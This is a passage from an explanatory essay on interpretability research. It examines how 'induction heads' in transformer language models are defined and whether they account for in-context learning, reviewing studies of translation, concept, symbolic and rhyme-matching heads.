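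A fixed score avoids this problem only if everyone measures it in the same way. Studies use random sequences of different lengths, and Luger and colleagues use ordinary text instead. Their induction score is the average attention to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a likely next word for reasons unrelated to repetition, so a score of 0.3 on their test is not equivalent to 0.3 on repeated random tokens.

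### Three heads in a large model

The main evidence that one head can do both literal and looser induction comes from the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied, which has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. They examine what three heads that pass the random-token test each do on other text.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
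| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 in the table, 26 in the text | 0.69 | 0.94 |

In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the literal copying head helps predict names that have already appeared and the phrase "a small son". When the first few sentences are repeated, it helps predict them in full.

To study the translation head, Olsson and colleagues gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then in French and German. As the model reads a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order but jumps where the languages differ in word order. On balance, the head's output directly raises the logit of the right translation, but it doesn't always do so. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process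 the output further.

This fits the translation head's low copying score of 0.20. The score is based on a ratio that runs from 0, when a head raises only other tokens in the sample, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended token. Olsson and colleagues rescale this ratio to run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.20 corresponds to a ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.47 for the literal copying head. The translation head still tends to copy, because a head that raised tokens in the sample indiscriminately would score near −1. But Olsson and colleagues say that all three heads score highly on both tests, which overstates the translation head's copying score.

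The pattern-matching head is the most interesting of the three, because its task requires the model to combine two categories. Each line of the prompt contains two words and a label:

- A month and an animal have the label 0.
- A month and a fruit have the label 1.
- A colour and an animal have the label 2.
- A colour and a fruit have the label 3.

Each line of the prompt gives a phrase and its label, such as "June grape: 1". At the colon before a label, the head mostly attends to earlier lines of the same type. At the end of "January bird", for example, it attends mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons goes to correct positions.

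That figure is well above what simpler rules would achieve. If all four types were equally common, a head that attended equally to every earlier label would put 25% of its attention on correct ones. A head that matched only the first category (month or colour) or only the second (animal or fruit) would reach 50%, because half of the lines it matched would differ in the other category. The head therefore seems to use both categories, though imperfectly.

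The disagreement about which layer the head is in affects how we explain its use of categories. In layer 26, the head could read categories that the 25 earlier layers had worked out, but in layer 8 it would have only seven layers before it, so the model would have to represent the categories quite early.

### What a few chosen heads can show

These examples show that a head that copies random tokens can also do something more abstract. Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might do both. It may follow a general rule that includes copying as a special case, just as translating English into English is the same as copying it. Or it may copy literally when it operates on the tokens themselves, and match more abstractly when it operates on the richer representations that earlier layers produce.

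The three examples do not show how common such heads are. Olsson and colleagues chose them from the model's 1,600 heads because they illustrate the behaviour. They report finding many induction heads that translate, but they give no count. They also do not test whether removing the three heads makes translation or labelling worse. This test matters because a head can attend to the right place and still contribute little if other heads do the same job.

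The comparison must also include heads that fail the random-token test. If many of them translate or match categories as well as the heads that pass, then passing the test has little to do with the more abstract ability. A survey would have to score every head on both random tokens and several looser tasks, then compare the two sets of scores.

### Semantic, concept and symbolic induction heads

Later researchers have applied the name to other heads, which differ from literal induction heads in different ways.

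In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren and colleagues study pairs of words linked by grammar or by the kind of fact recorded in a knowledge graph, such as a company and its founder. They report heads that attend to the first word in a pair and raise the logit of the second. They call these semantic induction heads and find that their formation correlates closely with the emergence of in-context learning.

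An induction head, as originally described, promotes B because B followed A earlier in the same text, whereas a semantic induction head can promote the founder's name without any earlier example of the pattern, because the model learned the connection in training. This is closer to recalling a stored association than to generalising from the context, so a semantic induction head does not clearly fit even the definition by analogy. A correlation between these heads and in-context learning would therefore lend little support to the 2022 hypothesis, even if it reflected a causal link.

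Concept induction heads are closer to the original induction heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues describe them in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* as heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. These heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens, where the model has gathered the word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues looked for concept heads with the same kind of transfer test they used for token-copying heads, but looked one token further ahead. If a head's output also makes the token after the next one more likely, the head probably carries a representation of the whole word. With a name such as "Dursleys", a token-copying head would promote only "D", while a concept head would also make "urs" more likely one step later.

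Models that lost their token-copying heads could still translate, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to concept heads. These models also paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of heads work independently and that concept heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

Removing the heads that copy tokens did not damage translation, which is evidence against the idea that literal and looser induction come from the same heads. The training experiment by Şahin and colleagues provides further evidence against it, since concept heads still developed in the HAPAX model, which has few strong induction heads.

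The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model may be a weaker counterexample than it seems. It scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, so it would count as an induction head if heads were ranked by attention, but might not if they were ranked by their effect on token copying. It could be a concept head that also matches random tokens. Checking this would require running the transfer test of Feucht and colleagues on it.

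Symbolic induction heads work on even more abstract material. Yang and colleagues propose a three-stage circuit in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). For a prompt in which each example follows the pattern ABA, such as "cat tree cat", it would work as follows:

1. Symbol abstraction heads in the early layers replace each word with a variable, according to how it relates to the others. "Cat" becomes A and "tree" becomes B.
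2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables from the earlier examples. After a new A and B, they predict A.
3. Retrieval heads in the later layers look up which word the variable stands for in the current example and promote it.

The second step is recognisably induction, because the heads predict what followed in similar positions earlier. But they operate on variables, and their output is not yet a word. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also develop symbol abstraction heads, which share some signatures with those in pretrained models.

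The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another related head, the deduction head, which Brinkmann and colleagues found in a transformer that searches for a path through a tree. In each of several consecutive layers, these heads move information one level up the tree, so the model can follow several branches in a single pass. The name "induction head" has come to cover copying a token, recalling a fact, copying a concept, continuing an abstract pattern and, in a variant, taking a step in a search.

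### Fuzzy matching with ordinary copying

Luger and colleagues studied a possible example of looser induction, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to track rhymes. In one text, a line ends in "dream" and a later one ends in "gleam". When the model reaches "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" has not appeared before.

To explain this, they broke the head's computation down into features, components of the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable properties. In a literal induction head, the main interaction would be between "the current token is X" in the query and "this token comes after X" in the key. Here it was between an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. As in the original circuit, the key records what came before the attended position, but it records a sound instead of a token.

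The output side of the head worked exactly as in literal induction. It detected that the token was a line break and promoted a line break. Only the matching was fuzzy. Luger and colleagues report other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

This is the best available support for a shared mechanism because it shows both halves of the computation, not just where the head attends. It also explains why the usual tests may miss such heads. According to Luger and colleagues, early heads often copy literally while middle-layer heads do fuzzier induction, which their induction score does not track because it counts only exact token matches.

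However, the explanation comes from a single pair of tokens, and such explanations can fail to generalise. Luger and colleagues analysed the head that connects the two halves of a year. Individual examples suggested that it worked for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Someone would need to test the rhyming head on many new pairs of words before concluding that it matches by sound.

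### How the definition changes the claim

The narrow definition makes the causal claim testable because it specifies which heads to remove. Under this definition, the claim looks doubtful for few-shot tasks in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt found that when they left the function vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. The claim has more support in tasks that require copying, where Saanum and colleagues found that removing every induction head reduced two models to chance on their token sequences.

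If induction heads are defined by their mechanism, most of these experiments are hard to interpret, because they select heads by behaviour and may remove some that work in another way. Under this definition, the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is well supported in very small models, where researchers can read the circuit from the weights, but largely untested elsewhere.

If induction heads are defined by analogy, most of the negative results don't refute the claim. When removing literal induction heads leaves few-shot learning intact, a defender can say that other heads were doing the fuzzier kind of induction. But the formula A′ B′ … A → B fits almost any use of examples. In the prompt "China: Beijing, Egypt:", "Egypt" resembles "China" because both are countries, and the answer "Cairo" resembles "Beijing" because both are capitals. Any head that reads the first pair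 and helps the model answer "Cairo" fits the formula, including a function vector head, which only represents the task.

The same problem arises for a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it copies content from the attended position, much as an induction head does. But it attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct answer, rather than to whatever followed a similar token. Whether it counts as an induction head depends on how closely it must resemble the original circuit.

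One way to limit the broad definition is to require that the content at the attended position determines the answer. Invented labels meet this requirement because the head can copy the label itself. Translating a sentence already in the prompt also meets it, because the attended word has the same meaning as the word the model has to produce next. The "Cairo" example doesn't, because "Lima" resembles "Beijing" as much as "Cairo" does, so the model has to use what it knows about Egypt. Neither does "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", because the words after the earlier colons mean "sea" and "bread", not "house".

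With that limit, the broad claim is still substantive, but it no longer covers abstractive few-shot tasks on its own. Induction could still help with those tasks by supplying information to function vector heads, but it would then be one contributor among several, which is weaker than the claim that it performs most in-context learning.

### The case for the broad definition

Olsson and colleagues stated the hypothesis in terms of resemblance from the start and used random tokens only to find the heads. Defenders of the broad definition can therefore fairly say that it was not invented to escape unfavorable evidence. Refuting the claim for literal copying in large models refutes a narrower hypothesis than the one originally proposed.

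They also had good reason to expect the mechanism to extend beyond identical tokens. An attention head compares vectors, not tokens, so a head that matches identical tokens may also match a word with its translation, without any change to its weights. If so, calling only the first behaviour induction would separate two uses of one mechanism. The rhyming head and the three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model support this argument.

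However, the argument combines two separate claims, that literal and looser induction use the same kind of circuit and that they use the same heads. The experiments of Feucht and colleagues are evidence against the second, at least for token copying and translation. They don't settle whether concept heads find their targets through keys that carry information from earlier positions, as in the original circuit. If concept heads do, the first claim could still be true, with different heads implementing the same kind of circuit separately.

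To test this, a researcher would have to specify the kind of resemblance in advance, using part of the data to work out which features a head matches on and then predicting where it will attend in new prompts. Otherwise, the researcher could always find some way in which the attended example resembles the current case.

The next step would be to change one part of the prompt at a time. If a head works by induction, replacing A′ with something unlike A should draw its attention away from B′, even though B′ has not changed. Replacing B′ should change the head's output. Blocking the earlier heads that carry information about A′ to the position of B′ should stop the matching. A head that only attends to plausible answers would keep attending to B′ after A′ was replaced. If a head represents only the task, its output would change little when B′ was replaced, as long as the new B′ fitted the same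 task.

Researchers could then apply these tests to every head in a model, including those with low scores on random tokens, and remove the ones that pass. This would show that the group matters for few-shot learning only if removing it did more harm than removing other heads from the same layers, including heads that use the examples in some other way. If nearly every head that reads the examples passed the tests, the definition would still be too broad to distinguish induction from in-context learning.
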